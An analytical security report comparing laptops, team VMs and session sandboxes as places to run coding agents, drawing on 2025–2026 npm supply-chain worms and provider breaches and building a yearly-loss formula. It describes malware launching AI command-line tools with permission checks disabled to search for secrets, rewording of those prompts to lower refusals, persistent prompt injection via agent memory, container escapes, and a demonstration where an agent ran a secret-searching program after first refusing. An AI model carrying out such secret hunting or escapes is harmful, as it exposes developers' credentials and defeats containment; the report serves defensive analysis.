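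The script also checked whether the victim had a command-line AI tool (Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q). If so, it started the tool with permission checks switched off and asked it to list files that might be worth stealing. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that this worked in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini could read only its working folder. In many other cases the tool searched only Nx's own folder. The attackers rewrote the request during the attack, and one version, which described the search as an authorised security test, led to more refusals. The AI tools' searches produced about 20,000 files in Wiz's sample, but they contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets.

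GitGuardian (2025), which sells software for finding leaked secrets, got a similar result. Only 95 of the 366 systems with a targeted AI tool produced the requested list. The ordinary part of the script, which read tokens and environment variables, did much more harm. GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets from 1,079 systems.

An agent's container would be a better target for this technique than the average victim's machine. Only a third of victims by GitGuardian's count, or about half by Wiz's, had an AI tool installed, and some of those tools had no working login. A container running Claude Code always has a tool with a working login. What the tool can find depends on what the developer has shared with the container, so the technique is dangerous mainly when the container can read the home folder. The Nx script also changed the victim's shell startup files so that opening a terminal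 would shut the machine down. In a container without the home folder, this would have damaged only the container.

Two days later the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767. Isolation could no longer help, because the attackers worked through GitHub and did not need access to the victims' machines.

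### Shai-Hulud, and where it ran

In the next attack, on 16 September 2025, attackers used uncancelled Nx tokens to release Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals publishing tokens and uses them to infect more packages. Datadog Security Labs thinks the same group was responsible for both attacks. It puts the total at more than 500 affected packages across this wave and two other npm incidents in the previous weeks.

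The second, larger wave began on 24 November 2025. Particle.news' *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Exposes 400,000 Developer Secrets Across NPM and GitHub* reports more than 800 infected package versions. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* reports more than 12,000 compromised machines, whose data the worm published in over 29,000 GitHub repositories. Entro Security's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* links the stolen data to 1,195 organisations, including banks and government bodies.

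Wiz also used files that recorded each machine's settings to work out what kinds of machine the worm had run on. It found that 23% of infections were on developers' machines and most of the rest were on build runners, the machines that automatically build and test software. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman*, citing Wiz's analysis, reports that 87% of the machines ran Linux and 76% of the infections were inside containers. The containers did not prevent the thefts, because the secrets were inside them too.

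In the Nx attack, by contrast, GitGuardian found that 85% of the victims' systems were Macs. The difference is probably due in part to how each attack sent out its data. The Nx script uploaded data only from machines that had GitHub's command-line tool and could create a repository in the victim's account. Developers' laptops are more likely than build runners to meet those conditions, and infected machines that didn't meet them are missing from the figures. Shai-Hulud 2.0 could use an earlier victim's account when it found no GitHub credentials, so it could upload data from almost any machine it infected.

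The 23% is therefore the better guide to where malicious packages run, but it doesn't show where they do the most damage. It counts infections rather than people, and a build system may install the same package many times a day. About half of the 24,000 settings files that Wiz recovered were duplicates. Build runners are only a rough stand-in for remote coding agents. Both install packages with nobody watching, but build runners more often hold publishing credentials.

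Those credentials can be valuable. In December 2025, thieves took about $7 million from users of Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet, through a malicious update to its browser extension. Trust Wallet's leaked build secrets had included credentials for the browser store that distributes the extension, and the company thinks the theft was probably connected to Shai-Hulud.

A bug limited the damage from the second wave. The worm tried to collect secrets from three cloud providers, but the file meant to hold them was always empty. Wiz suspects that a failure with any one provider stopped the whole step. The bug spared remote machines with powerful cloud roles, but a later attacker could easily fix it.

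### The campaigns of 2026

| Date | Target | Malicious releases | How the attackers got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | LiteLLM and telnyx, on the Python registry PyPI | Four releases of two packages | A publishing token stolen through a security scanner |
| 11 May | TanStack | 84 versions of 42 packages | A poisoned build cache |
| May | Nx Console, an editor extension | One version | A contributor's machine |
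| 1 June | Red Hat's cloud packages | At least 32 packages | An employee's GitHub account |
| 4 August | keyv and cacheable (ChainDrop) | 2,251 versions of 452 packages | A maintainer's GitHub account |

The March attacks began in build systems. Attackers poisoned Trivy, a scanner that many teams run to find vulnerabilities, and used it to steal secrets from the pipelines that ran it. The stolen secrets included LiteLLM's publishing credentials, according to Desimone, a researcher at Elastic. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the same campaign through another npm worm and a second security scanner. After the attack, LiteLLM and Telnyx both switched to Trusted Publishers, PyPI (2026) reports. Under this system, a package registry accepts releases from a particular build pipeline, so nobody has to store a permanent publishing token.

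TanStack already used that system. Rapid7, a security company, says the attackers got their code into the genuine build pipeline and took its temporary publishing token from memory. They published all 84 versions in about six minutes. The same day's campaign compromised over 170 packages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*.

About 80 minutes later, a contributor to Nx installed one of the TanStack packages while working on an outside project. That project's settings required packages to be at least seven days old, according to Nx, but this did not prevent the infection. The malware stole the contributor's GitHub credentials, and attackers used them to publish a malicious version of the Nx Console extension. One of the people who installed it worked at GitHub. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) reports that the attackers used that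 employee's device to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

Two of the links in this chain were individual developers' machines. One such machine can matter more than hundreds of build runners if its owner has access to something many other people install. The contributor would have been much safer opening the outside project in a session sandbox, which would not have contained the Nx credentials.

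The Red Hat attack also started with one person's access. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attackers used an employee's GitHub account to add code without review and have Red Hat's own pipeline publish it. The packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of which pipeline built them. Maher (2026), in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, points out that ChainDrop's packages did too. A lack of provenance had helped to expose the Nx attack of 2025, but provenance can't show whether the code that went into the pipeline was malicious.

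Integrity360 names Deliveroo and ServiceTitan among the organisations affected by the ChainDrop worm. Both Integrity360 and *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) put the affected packages' monthly downloads at about two billion. That figure measures how often people and build systems normally download the packages, not how many machines the worm infected.

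*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September an already documented Shai-Hulud payload reappeared in four npm releases and got past npm's malware scanning. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a slower campaign, MALFEX, which had published only eight packages since August 2023. A seven-day waiting period works well against a worm that researchers spot on the first day, but does little against a malicious package that nobody notices for months.

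### Images, kits, skills and tool servers

Agents depend on several things besides ordinary packages, and each is another way in.

In April 2026, attackers who hijacked the build pipeline of elementary-data, a Python package, also published a malicious container image. According to the security company Snyk, the image appeared four minutes after the package and took over the "latest" tag, which many people use instead of naming a version. A laptop may keep using an old local copy for months, which protects it from a new malicious image but also delays the fix. A remote service that downloads the image for each new machine receives both malicious versions and fixes sooner. Pinning the image by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents, prevents unexpected changes on both laptops and remote hosts.

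Kits and skills are harder to check because they can contain instructions as well as code. A skill is typically a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. Anthropic notes that the usual checks (pinning a version, verifying its signature and reading the source) address hostile code but miss prompt injection. A developer's approval can also still apply after a kit or skill changes, as with the Docker Sandboxes flaw that let an updated kit redirect keys.

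Anthropic argues that it matters whether an MCP server or similar tool server is local or remote. A developer can read a local tool's code and pin its version so that it won't change, but the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after the developer has approved it. Anthropic keeps reviewing the tools in its own directory and advises people to treat all others as untrusted and try them first with fake data.

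This is a good argument for pinned local tools, but many aren't pinned. Editors often update extensions automatically, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security responded to the Nx Console attack by advising high-security organisations to turn off automatic updates. A local tool server may also run outside the agent's container with the developer's permissions. If it does, a hostile one can do more damage than a hostile remote server, which receives only what the agent sends it.

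Moving the agent to a vendor's cloud can force this choice. According to Anthropic, local tool servers don't run in Claude Cowork's cloud sessions, so a cloud session has to use remote tools or go through the app on the user's laptop. The company using the agent gets a cleaner sandbox but has to trust more software that it can't pin to a specific version.

A project's own settings can also start a tool. Maher describes research by the monitoring company Datadog in which a project's settings ran code in Codex and Claude Code after the user had trusted the project but before the first prompt. The ChainDrop worm similarly added hooks to repositories so that its code would run when someone opened the project in VS Code or started Claude Code there. It committed these changes under the author name "claude", which would attract little attention in a project where an agent commits changes all day.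 Datadog advises opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment with no sensitive credentials, and a session sandbox mostly fits that description.

### From one cache to a whole fleet

Remote machines share more than laptops do. Reinstalling the same packages for every session is slow, so teams keep a shared cache of downloaded packages or build one image with everything already installed. Anyone who can change that cache can affect every machine that uses it.

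SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* explains how the TanStack attack worked. An outsider proposed a change to the project, and an automated job ran the outsider's code while checking it. The job saved altered packages to a cache shared with other jobs. When the release pipeline later loaded the cache, the attackers' code ran there with permission to publish. The attack therefore didn't require the first job to hold valuable credentials.

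A similar path could exist among coding agents. If an agent that reads strangers' bug reports can write to the same package cache as an agent that prepares releases, an attack on the first can reach the second without either agent leaving its container. Giving jobs that handle untrusted material a separate cache, or read-only access to the shared one, would close this path. Maher notes that an attacker could also use the recent containerd flaws to poison a shared cache.

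The number of machines affected depends on how many start before somebody notices the compromise. Suppose a company starts 200 agent sessions from one poisoned image, spread evenly over an eight-hour day. If it takes four hours to find the problem, which is how long the malicious Nx versions were available, 100 sessions will have run the malware. Replacing the image once will then make every later session clean. With 200 laptops, fewer people might install the package that morning, but somebody would have to check every laptop.

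A private package service can keep an attack going after the public registry has removed the malicious versions. Wiz traced about 5% of the late Shai-Hulud 2.0 infections to private registries and local caches that still supplied those versions. Some build systems are set to use cached copies first because this is faster, so they keep using a package after npm has withdrawn it.

### What survives a reset

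After an attack, the simplest response is to delete the agent's environment and start again. This may not remove everything the attacker left behind, depending on where they left it.

| What the attacker left | After deleting the container | After destroying a remote machine |
|---|---|---|
| A program running in the container | Gone | Gone |
| Changes to a shared project folder | Still there | Gone, unless someone has pushed them |
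| A poisoned image or cache | Still there | Still there if other machines share it |
| A backdoor on the host | Still there | Gone |
| Text in an agent's saved memory | Still there if stored outside the container | Still there if the vendor stores it in the user's account |
| A change merged into the project | Still there | Still there |
| A copied credential | Works until it expires or someone revokes it | The same |

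A session sandbox is reset automatically, but a team's VM is reset only if somebody rebuilds it. According to Unit 42, the second wave of the Shai-Hulud worm tried to register each infected machine as a build runner for a GitHub repository, which would let the attackers send it more work later. This creates a lasting back door on a VM that a team keeps for a year, but in a session sandbox it would disappear when the session ended.

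Few people erase a laptop after every suspicious installation. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malicious Nx Console extension installed a backdoor on Macs that checked GitHub for new commands. Shai-Hulud 2.0 also persisted on developers' machines. npm removed the malicious packages quickly, but 100 to 200 new repositories of stolen data appeared every day for another month. Wiz found that more than 90% of these late infections came from one malicious editor extension.

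The registry had reverted the extension to its previous version on 26 November. But editors update only to a higher version number, so those with the malicious version kept it. After a request from Wiz, the extension's maintainers published a clean version with a higher number on 24 December, and within five days the daily count had dropped to a handful. Almost all of the lasting infections were on developers' machines, although these were a minority of the original infections.

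Deleting a session may not help if the VM starts from an image that an attacker has changed. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes this flaw in Claude Cowork on Macs. Before starting its local VM, the application checked that the image file existed and had the right version label, but not whether anyone had altered the contents. A program running as the ordinary user could change the image, and the attacker's code would then run in every later session and could reach the folders the user had connected. The entry confirms the flaw in versions from 1.1348.0 to 1.2278.0.

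This attack requires code already running on the laptop as the user, and such code can read the user's folders anyway. The attack gives the attacker a hiding place that the laptop's security software can't inspect. An agent confined to the VM normally couldn't change the image file, which is stored on the laptop, but SharedRoot gave an agent write access to the whole Mac. If one version of Cowork had both flaws, an agent could in principle have rewritten the VM meant to contain it. A vendor's cloud avoids this problem as long as code in a session can't write to the image used to start the next session.

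Agents also carry information from one session to the next. Anthropic lists standing instruction files, saved memory, shared workspaces and the stored state of scheduled agents as places where a prompt injection can persist. A new sandbox offers little protection if the agent starts by loading a poisoned note from an earlier session. Instruction files are easy to inspect because they usually sit in the repository, where a reviewer can see each change, but people are more likely to forget about memory stored in a vendor's account.

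ChainDrop's hooks also survive any reset, because they are in the repository. Opening an old branch months later could reinfect a laptop or infect a new cloud session. Teams therefore have to clean the repository before they restart their agents.

### Finding out what happened

Companies usually protect their laptops with endpoint monitoring, software that records which programs run and checks for suspicious behaviour. Elastic's product, for example, has rules for the unusual chain of programs that ChainDrop started during installation. On a Linux laptop, this software can normally monitor the processes in a container because they use the laptop's own kernel. It can't do so if the agent runs in a local VM, as in Claude Cowork, or in a vendor's cloud. A team's remote VM can be the easiest place to monitor an agent closely, since the team can install the software on the VM itself.

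Destroying a sandbox to remove malware also destroys the files, running processes and temporary data that an investigator would want to examine. These may be the only record of what the malware read. A team can copy a suspicious VM's disk before deleting it, but with a vendor's sandbox it usually has to rely on logs kept elsewhere.

| Log kept outside the sandbox | What it can recover | What it may miss |
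|---|---|---|
| GitHub's audit log | New repositories, private ones made public, unusual copying | Activity in employees' personal accounts |
| Build system's log | Which jobs installed the package, unexpected changes | Runs that the attacker deleted |
| Package service's log | Which machines downloaded the malicious version | What it did there |
| Network proxy's log | Destinations and times | The contents of an encrypted upload |
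| Agent's activity log | The agent's requests and commands | What an install script did silently |

The last gap matters most for coding agents. Anthropic offers activity logs for Cowork through a compliance interface and the standard OpenTelemetry format. These logs can show that an agent installed a package, but the install script is a separate program, so they may not show that the script then read a settings file and contacted GitHub. Comparing the agent's log with the proxy's is more informative, because an upload seconds after an installation looks suspicious even if the destination is approved.

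GitHub's logs were useful after the Nx attack, but the stolen data often appeared in employees' personal accounts, which their companies' audit logs don't cover. Wiz contacted more than 50 badly affected organisations, and the vast majority had not known about the attack. Shai-Hulud 2.0 made the search harder by publishing some victims' data under other victims' accounts, so a company could have lost its secrets even if it found nothing in its own account.

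Attackers also remove evidence from outside logs when they can. The people who stole the Nx publishing token deleted the branches and build runs they had used. The project's maintainers still worked backwards from the stolen token, with help from outsiders who had noticed parts of the attack. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends checking build logs for unexpected copying of repositories, changes to access controls and suspicious commits, especially from automated accounts. A company that sends these logs to a separate system as they are written can still check the copies if an attacker alters or deletes the originals.

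Collecting evidence of an attack can spread the attack if agents read the evidence. When Anthropic's staff shared the prompt from their phishing exercise in the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

If no log shows what the malware read, it is safest to assume it read everything it could reach. In a session sandbox, that may be one repository and a token that has since expired. Nx recommended that developers who installed the malicious Nx Console extension replace every credential stored on the machine, and any that the machine's signed-in password manager and cloud tools could have supplied.

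## Which variables decide the comparison?

The expected loss depends more on which credentials an attacker can obtain, and what those credentials give access to, than on where the agent runs. A laptop and a team's VM that expose equally powerful credentials are about equally risky, and keeping those credentials out of the agent's reach helps far more than moving the agent from one to the other. Location becomes important when valuable credentials sit just outside the container. An attacker who escapes the container on a laptop can then reach them immediately, while one who escapes a session sandbox may find nothing that belongs to the developer.

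### A formula for yearly loss

Risk analysts often estimate a yearly loss by multiplying how often attacks happen, how likely each one is to succeed and how much damage a success does. Pieters, Lukszo and colleagues give an example in *Reconciling Malicious and Accidental Risk in Cyber Security*. If four attacks come in ten years, half of them succeed and each success costs €1,000, the expected loss is €200 a year. Anthropic similarly divides the risk of its own agents into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It reports that better safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access.

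For a coding agent, it helps to divide the chance of success into three parts and to treat each credential separately:

expected yearly loss = λ × Σ(q × g × u × v)

The sign Σ means multiplying the terms in brackets for each credential and adding up the results.

| Symbol | Meaning | What mostly determines it |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Hostile runs a year | How many sessions there are, and what the agent reads and installs |
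| q | Chance that the attacker obtains the credential in a hostile run | Whether it is inside the container and, if not, how easily the attacker can get out |
| g | Chance that the attacker can reach what the credential opens | Network rules |
| u | Chance that the credential still works | Its lifetime, the attacker's delay and revocation |
| v | Loss if the attacker uses it | Its permissions |

A hostile run is a session in which something, such as a malicious package or a hidden instruction, turns the agent or its tools against the developer. Host contents determine q and v, and reachability determines g. Credential lifetime determines u, which the token-validity formula roughly estimates. If λ is the same in each place, changing it scales every total equally and doesn't affect the ranking.

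### Four setups compared

All the numbers in this comparison are invented, and every v is in the same arbitrary units. The example assumes two hostile runs a year (λ = 2). Every setup gives the agent a narrow token, such as one that can push changes to a single repository. The agent needs this token for its work, so an attacker who controls the agent can always use it (q = g = 1). With u = 0.5 and v = 5, the token adds 2 × 0.5 × 5 = 5 to every total.

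Even a careful setup usually contains a credential like this token. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) notes that an agent could leak the key it uses to log in to its AI provider.

Three of the setups also have a broad credential somewhere on the machine, with g = 1, u = 0.9 and v = 100.

| Setup | q for the broad credential | Loss from it | Total with the narrow token |
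|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with long-lived keys that the agent can read | 1 | 180 | 185 |
| Team's VM, kept for months, with an equally broad cloud role | 1 | 180 | 185 |
| Laptop with the same keys outside the container | 0.02 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Session sandbox on a host with no other secrets | No such credential | 0 | 5 |

Moving the agent from the first laptop to the team's VM brings no security benefit. The VM keeps renewing its role credentials, so u is as high as for a permanent key. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), which studies agents in the cloud, likewise treats credentials automatically available to an agent as a major risk.

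Taking the keys out of the container lowers the laptop's total by 176.4. Then moving the agent to a session sandbox lowers the total by only another 3.6, so about 98% of the possible improvement can be achieved with the agent still on the laptop.

Anthropic's cloud sessions of Claude Code nearly match the last row. They keep the user's GitHub token outside the VM and let Claude reach only the repository in which the session started, even if the user has connected others, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The row no longer applies if the user adds a powerful key to the session.

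### When location matters

The two lowest totals are close only because the chance of escape is so low. The laptop's total is 5 + 180 × the chance of escape, so it rises quickly if the container is weaker than the developer thinks.

| Chance of escape in a hostile run | Laptop with keys outside the container | Session sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 8.6 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 41 | 5 |

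At 0.2, the laptop's expected loss is about eight times the session sandbox's. An attacker who gets out of the sandbox finds nothing else that belongs to the developer, so the sandbox's total doesn't change. The provider may lose a lot, but the formula includes only the developer's losses.

Developers can't use the measured escape rates to choose the right row of this table, but the rates have generally risen with newer models. As models improve, developers who rely on a container to protect powerful keys will therefore gain more from a separate host, unless they strengthen the container.

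The separate host doesn't have to be in the cloud. A spare computer with nothing valuable on it would also have a total of 5 if its owner erased it regularly and isolated it from other machines. In *Coding Agents in KVM*, Nagashima (2026) considers a dedicated machine a credible choice for people who have the hardware, though it doesn't protect the credentials they give the agent. A team's VM that keeps its broad role away from the container would have the same total as the isolated laptop, which is 8.6 or 41 depending on the chance of escape.

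An attacker can also obtain a key held outside the container without escaping. In the Docker Sandboxes flaw that Endor Labs described, the credential proxy could send the real key to an attacker while the microVM remained intact. If a flaw like this exposes the key in 5% of hostile runs, in addition to the 2% chance of escape, q is about 0.07 and the laptop's total roughly doubles, from 8.6 to about 17. A provider's proxy could have a similar flaw, so this favours setups with no powerful key to inject, rather than remote hosts in general.

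### What the attacker can reach

Lowering g can protect a credential that the agent has already read. On the laptop with readable keys, the total falls from 185 to 23 if strict traffic rules reduce g from 1 to 0.1. The rules have to stop the attacker from using the key inside the container. They also have to stop the attacker from sending it out, because most cloud keys work from anywhere.

A remote host can be riskier than a laptop when a credential works only from a particular network. Suppose the agent needs the password to a company database that accepts connections only from the company's private network. The other numbers stay as before, with q = 1, u = 0.9 and v = 100.

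| Where the agent runs | g | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop that is on the company's VPN 30% of the time | 0.3 | 59 |
| Team's VM on the database's network | 1 | 185 |
| Session sandbox with no link to the company's network | 0 | 5 |
| Session sandbox with a permanent link to that network | 1 | 185 |

Moving the agent from the laptop to the team's VM triples the expected loss here, and so does moving it to a session sandbox with a permanent link. But the laptop's g is 0.3 only if the attacker has to act at a random moment. Malware that stays in the container can wait until the developer connects to the VPN, and g then approaches 1 on the laptop too. Deleting the container after each task gives the malware less time to wait.

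### A failure at the provider

The session sandbox's total of 5 leaves out the chance that an attacker breaks into the provider and takes customers' credentials from there. That can happen without any hostile run in the customer's own sessions, so it needs a separate term:

added yearly loss = p × u × v

Here p is the yearly chance that an attacker takes a particular stored credential from the provider.

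This risk became much more credible in October 2026, when at least nine platforms for AI developers disclosed security incidents. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, found no single flaw behind the incidents, but the public reports all described attackers looking for customers' stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. One of the platforms was Northflank, which Cohen and Fogel had included in their comparison of sandbox products. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) quotes the company's advice to "assume all environment variables have been decrypted". Another platform, Zeabur, is closing down because of a breach that, according to Lojo (2026) in *Zeabur Breach Exposes 321,810 Accounts*, exposed 321,810 accounts.

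For example, this could reverse the order if a developer who uses a session sandbox also stores the broad key with the same provider, perhaps to deploy the application. The agent can't read or use this key, so hostile runs don't affect it. With u = 0.9 and v = 100 as before, the provider term is 90 × p.

| Yearly chance that the provider loses the key (p) | Total for the session sandbox |
|---|---|
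| 0 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 5.9 |
| 0.04 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 14 |

The session sandbox and the isolated laptop are equally risky at p = 0.04 if the laptop's chance of escape is 2%, and at p = 0.4 if it is 20%. For a developer who stores only the narrow token with the provider, even p = 0.1 adds only 0.25.

Nobody knows the value of p. Nine incidents in a month is a lot, but no one has counted how many similar platforms had none, and some of the affected platforms don't run agents' code. A breach also doesn't expose every customer. After the November 2026 breach at Airbyte, which moves data between companies' applications, Tricot (2026) reported in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* that attackers had read the credentials of about 20% of its cloud customers, or that Airbyte couldn't rule this out for them. If a provider had a 20% yearly chance of a breach that exposed a fifth of its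 customers, p would be 0.04, the value at which the order changes.

A customer can still reduce u and v after the provider has lost a key. In the two cases that Read and McCarthy traced, somebody tested the key within 30 minutes of its theft. In one of them, the attackers waited four days before using the key heavily, then made about 800,000 requests to AI models in 30 hours, until the key's owner intervened. Replacing the key during those four days would have prevented most of the damage. Nagashima recommends spending caps that the AI provider enforces, and warns that a budget alert doesn't stop spending.

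Even when p is 0.04 and the two setups have the same average loss, the risk to a company can differ. In a company with 200 developers on isolated laptops, 400 hostile runs a year lead to about eight escapes, each with a loss of 90. If the developers instead all keep broad keys with one provider, and a breach there exposes all the keys at once, the company loses nothing to such breaches in most years and 18,000 in about one year in 25. The average is 720 a year in both cases, but a company that could survive eight small losses a year might not survive one large loss.

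Developers who avoid hosted sandboxes still depend on shared suppliers. On 29 October 2026, attackers put a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. Their access began with a stolen key for Fireworks AI, another of the nine platforms. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the attack exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempted backdoor. Teams that host their own remote environments also depend on suppliers. The registry of Coder, a self-hosted product, distributed modules that stole cloud and SSH credentials (eSecurity Planet, *Coder Registry Compromise*, 2026).

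The breach at Airbyte did not affect the parts of its hybrid product that ran on customers' own infrastructure. But nine days after the break-in, the attacker published tampered versions of Airbyte's software that could steal credentials from people who had installed it on their own machines. A fair comparison therefore has to include supplier risk for the laptop as well as for the session sandbox, and count only the difference as the sandbox's disadvantage.

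### The dispute over local and remote defaults

The best-known arguments for moving agents off laptops compare setups that differ in much more than location. *The Laptop Is the Wrong Place to Run Coding Agents*, by the photo-editing software company Photoroom, describes a local agent running alongside the developer's cloud credentials, SSH configuration and browser sessions. Photoroom prefers remote containers where agents have full permissions but limited credentials, network access and connections to internal systems. In the worked comparison, this change reduces the figure from 185 to about 5, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the limits.

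Photoroom argues that people and agents should have different permissions, whether or not it is possible to limit developers' access on their laptops. This is right, but a developer can also give an agent on a laptop its own token with narrow permissions.

Photoroom doesn't sell agent hosting, but it does have an interest in running many agents at once, and has already merged hundreds of pull requests that agents wrote and people reviewed. It argues convincingly that one person can't safely monitor ten to fifteen agents on a laptop. However, running more agents also raises λ. Ten times as many similar sessions would lead to roughly ten times as many hostile runs, and the session sandbox's total would rise from 5 to 50. The total for the same work on isolated laptops would be 86, so the remote host is still the better place for it. But a company that moves to remote agents so that it can run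 many more of them shouldn't expect its total risk to fall.

The choice of remote product also matters. Photoroom compared three products in April 2026 and found that permissions in OpenAI's Codex cloud seemed to apply more to a whole workspace than to each task. If a broader token raises v from 5 to 50, the session sandbox's total is again 50. That is much better than the laptop with readable keys, as Photoroom says, but worse than the isolated laptop with a narrow token.

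Vendors of remote sandboxes make a similar case and have a commercial interest in it. In *Agentics*, Amol Kapoor of Nori, which sells remote agents, calls local coding agents "inherently unsafe". Kapoor admits to running Claude Code on a laptop with its permission checks off and fears it will one day delete everything. Nori's agents run in fresh microVMs with a credential proxy. This is a good design, but Docker Sandboxes offers both protections on a laptop. The danger Kapoor describes therefore comes from running an agent without those protections.

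*Why coding agents belong in remote sandboxes*, from another vendor, Superconductor, is more careful. It accepts that local sandboxes have become much better and can suit an individual's lighter tasks. Its best argument is that a company can set policy centrally for remote sandboxes. Suppose 200 developers have isolated laptops, but 20 of them leave the keys readable. The average total rises from 8.6 to about 26, and those 20 laptops account for 70% of the combined total. But central control can also spread a mistake. If the company accidentally gives its standard remote environment a broad role, every developer's total is 185.

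Docker, which sells a microVM product, argues for microVMs on the laptop partly because it thinks coding agents run there. It promises that a compromised agent has "no path back to the host". If that were true, the chance of escape would be zero and the laptop would match the session sandbox at 5. The proxy flaw is a reason for developers not to count on this, even with a strong microVM. Docker's *Architecture* also explains that a local sandbox keeps its installed packages and files until somebody removes it, so a powerful key left inside by one task would be readable in the next, with q = 1.

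Šelajev (2026), who works for Docker, warns in *Agents need real sandboxes* that developers will bypass a sandbox that makes their work miserable, and this concern deserves weight. To show why a model's own caution can't replace a sandbox, Šelajev describes a demonstration in which an agent wrote a program that searched for secrets but refused to run it. After Šelajev cleared the conversation and asked again, the agent ran it. Šelajev acknowledges that a sandbox doesn't limit what an agent can do with permissions it has legitimately received. In the formula, this is the narrow token's 5, which isolation doesn't remove.

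Nagashima, at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues for running agents in VMs on the user's own hardware. Nagashima has no product to sell, but the paper does present Nagashima's own open-source tool, which gives an agent administrator rights inside a VM and keeps the user's account passwords and administrative sessions outside it. Nagashima values being able to choose the agent, the AI provider and where the data goes, none of which appears in the formula. Because a compromised VM would still expose the project's code, Nagashima recommends the design for research projects that don't mainly depend on keeping their code secret.

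Local microVMs use the same kind of isolation as many hosted platforms, as Prasakis notes, so the main difference between the two is what else is on the host machine.

Cohen and Fogel compared 14 sandbox products for Pillar Security and concluded that the credentials inside a sandbox matter more than the isolation technology. Pillar sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if customers think isolation is insufficient, but the formula supports the conclusion when the cloud keys are inside the sandbox. In that case, q is 1 in both a microVM and a container, and the total is 185 for either. The conclusion doesn't extend to keys outside the sandbox, where a technology that cuts the chance of escape from 0.2 to 0.02 reduces the total from 41 to 8.6.

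The most persuasive reason to prefer a remote host is that people don't know what is on their laptops. Alpert (2025), a developer writing about personal use, thinks it is too hard to be confident that a whole laptop contains nothing too sensitive for an agent to reach. The formula includes only the credentials somebody remembers to list. If the isolated laptop's shared folder contains one forgotten key as powerful as the others, its total rises from 8.6 to about 189. A fresh sandbox starts almost empty, so its list is much easier to get right. Alpert favours VMs in general as well as cloud environments, and a new local VM has the same advantage if the developer doesn't share old folders with it.

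That emptiness is a disadvantage for some work. Haldar, in *The tension between local and cloud agents*, values local agents because they can use a signed-in browser and log in to other machines with the owner's keys. Moving such an agent to the cloud would mean moving those keys and sessions too, which would leave q and v as high as before. Haldar still considers the cloud the right environment for companies' agents, which more often need only a few narrow credentials.

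### Where the formula can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that they are independent, but an attacker's success at one step often makes the next easier. Suppose the isolated laptop has a traffic filter that lowers g to 0.1 for the broad keys. With a 2% chance of escape, the formula gives a total of about 5.4. But an attacker who escapes to the laptop may be able to switch off the filter, so g may be 1 after an escape. The correct total is then 8.6 again. The same attacker can also wait for new tokens, which raises u.

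Detection has a similar problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lowers its estimate of expected damage according to the chance that somebody notices an attack in time and repairs the damage. It adds that capable attackers suppress logs and try to stay ahead of repairs, so this chance falls when the possible damage is greatest.

Losses don't always add up either. Cox (2008) notes this problem with similar formulas in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*. If a laptop holds two keys that can each delete the same database, the formula counts the loss twice, though the attacker can delete the database only once.

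The rates are also mostly unknown. Pieters and colleagues explain that companies are reluctant to share information about security incidents, and that past data can't show how often attackers would strike after a defence nobody has installed yet. An error in λ doesn't change the order of the four setups, but it can change whether an improvement is worth the trouble. Moving from the isolated laptop to the session sandbox saves 3.6 with two hostile runs a year, but only 0.18 with one hostile run in ten years, which may not justify changing how everybody works.

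Attackers who adapt are the hardest problem, because their choices depend on the defences. In a prompt injection test that Anthropic cites, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. λ therefore depends partly on how much the attacker wants to succeed. If many developers move their keys to a few providers, those providers become more attractive targets and p rises. Read and McCarthy think this is already happening with AI credentials, because a market for stolen access makes them easy to sell. Pieters and colleagues point out that a defence can also work better than the formula predicts if it persuades attackers to give up, or worse if they switch to another route.

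*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how an attacker's ability to adapt can make the best-looking defence the wrong one. In its example, attack A has a 30% chance of success, attack B has a 60% chance, and either could kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each. By the formula, the defender should protect fully against B, since a rational attacker would choose it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, protecting fully against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting partly against both saves 576,000.

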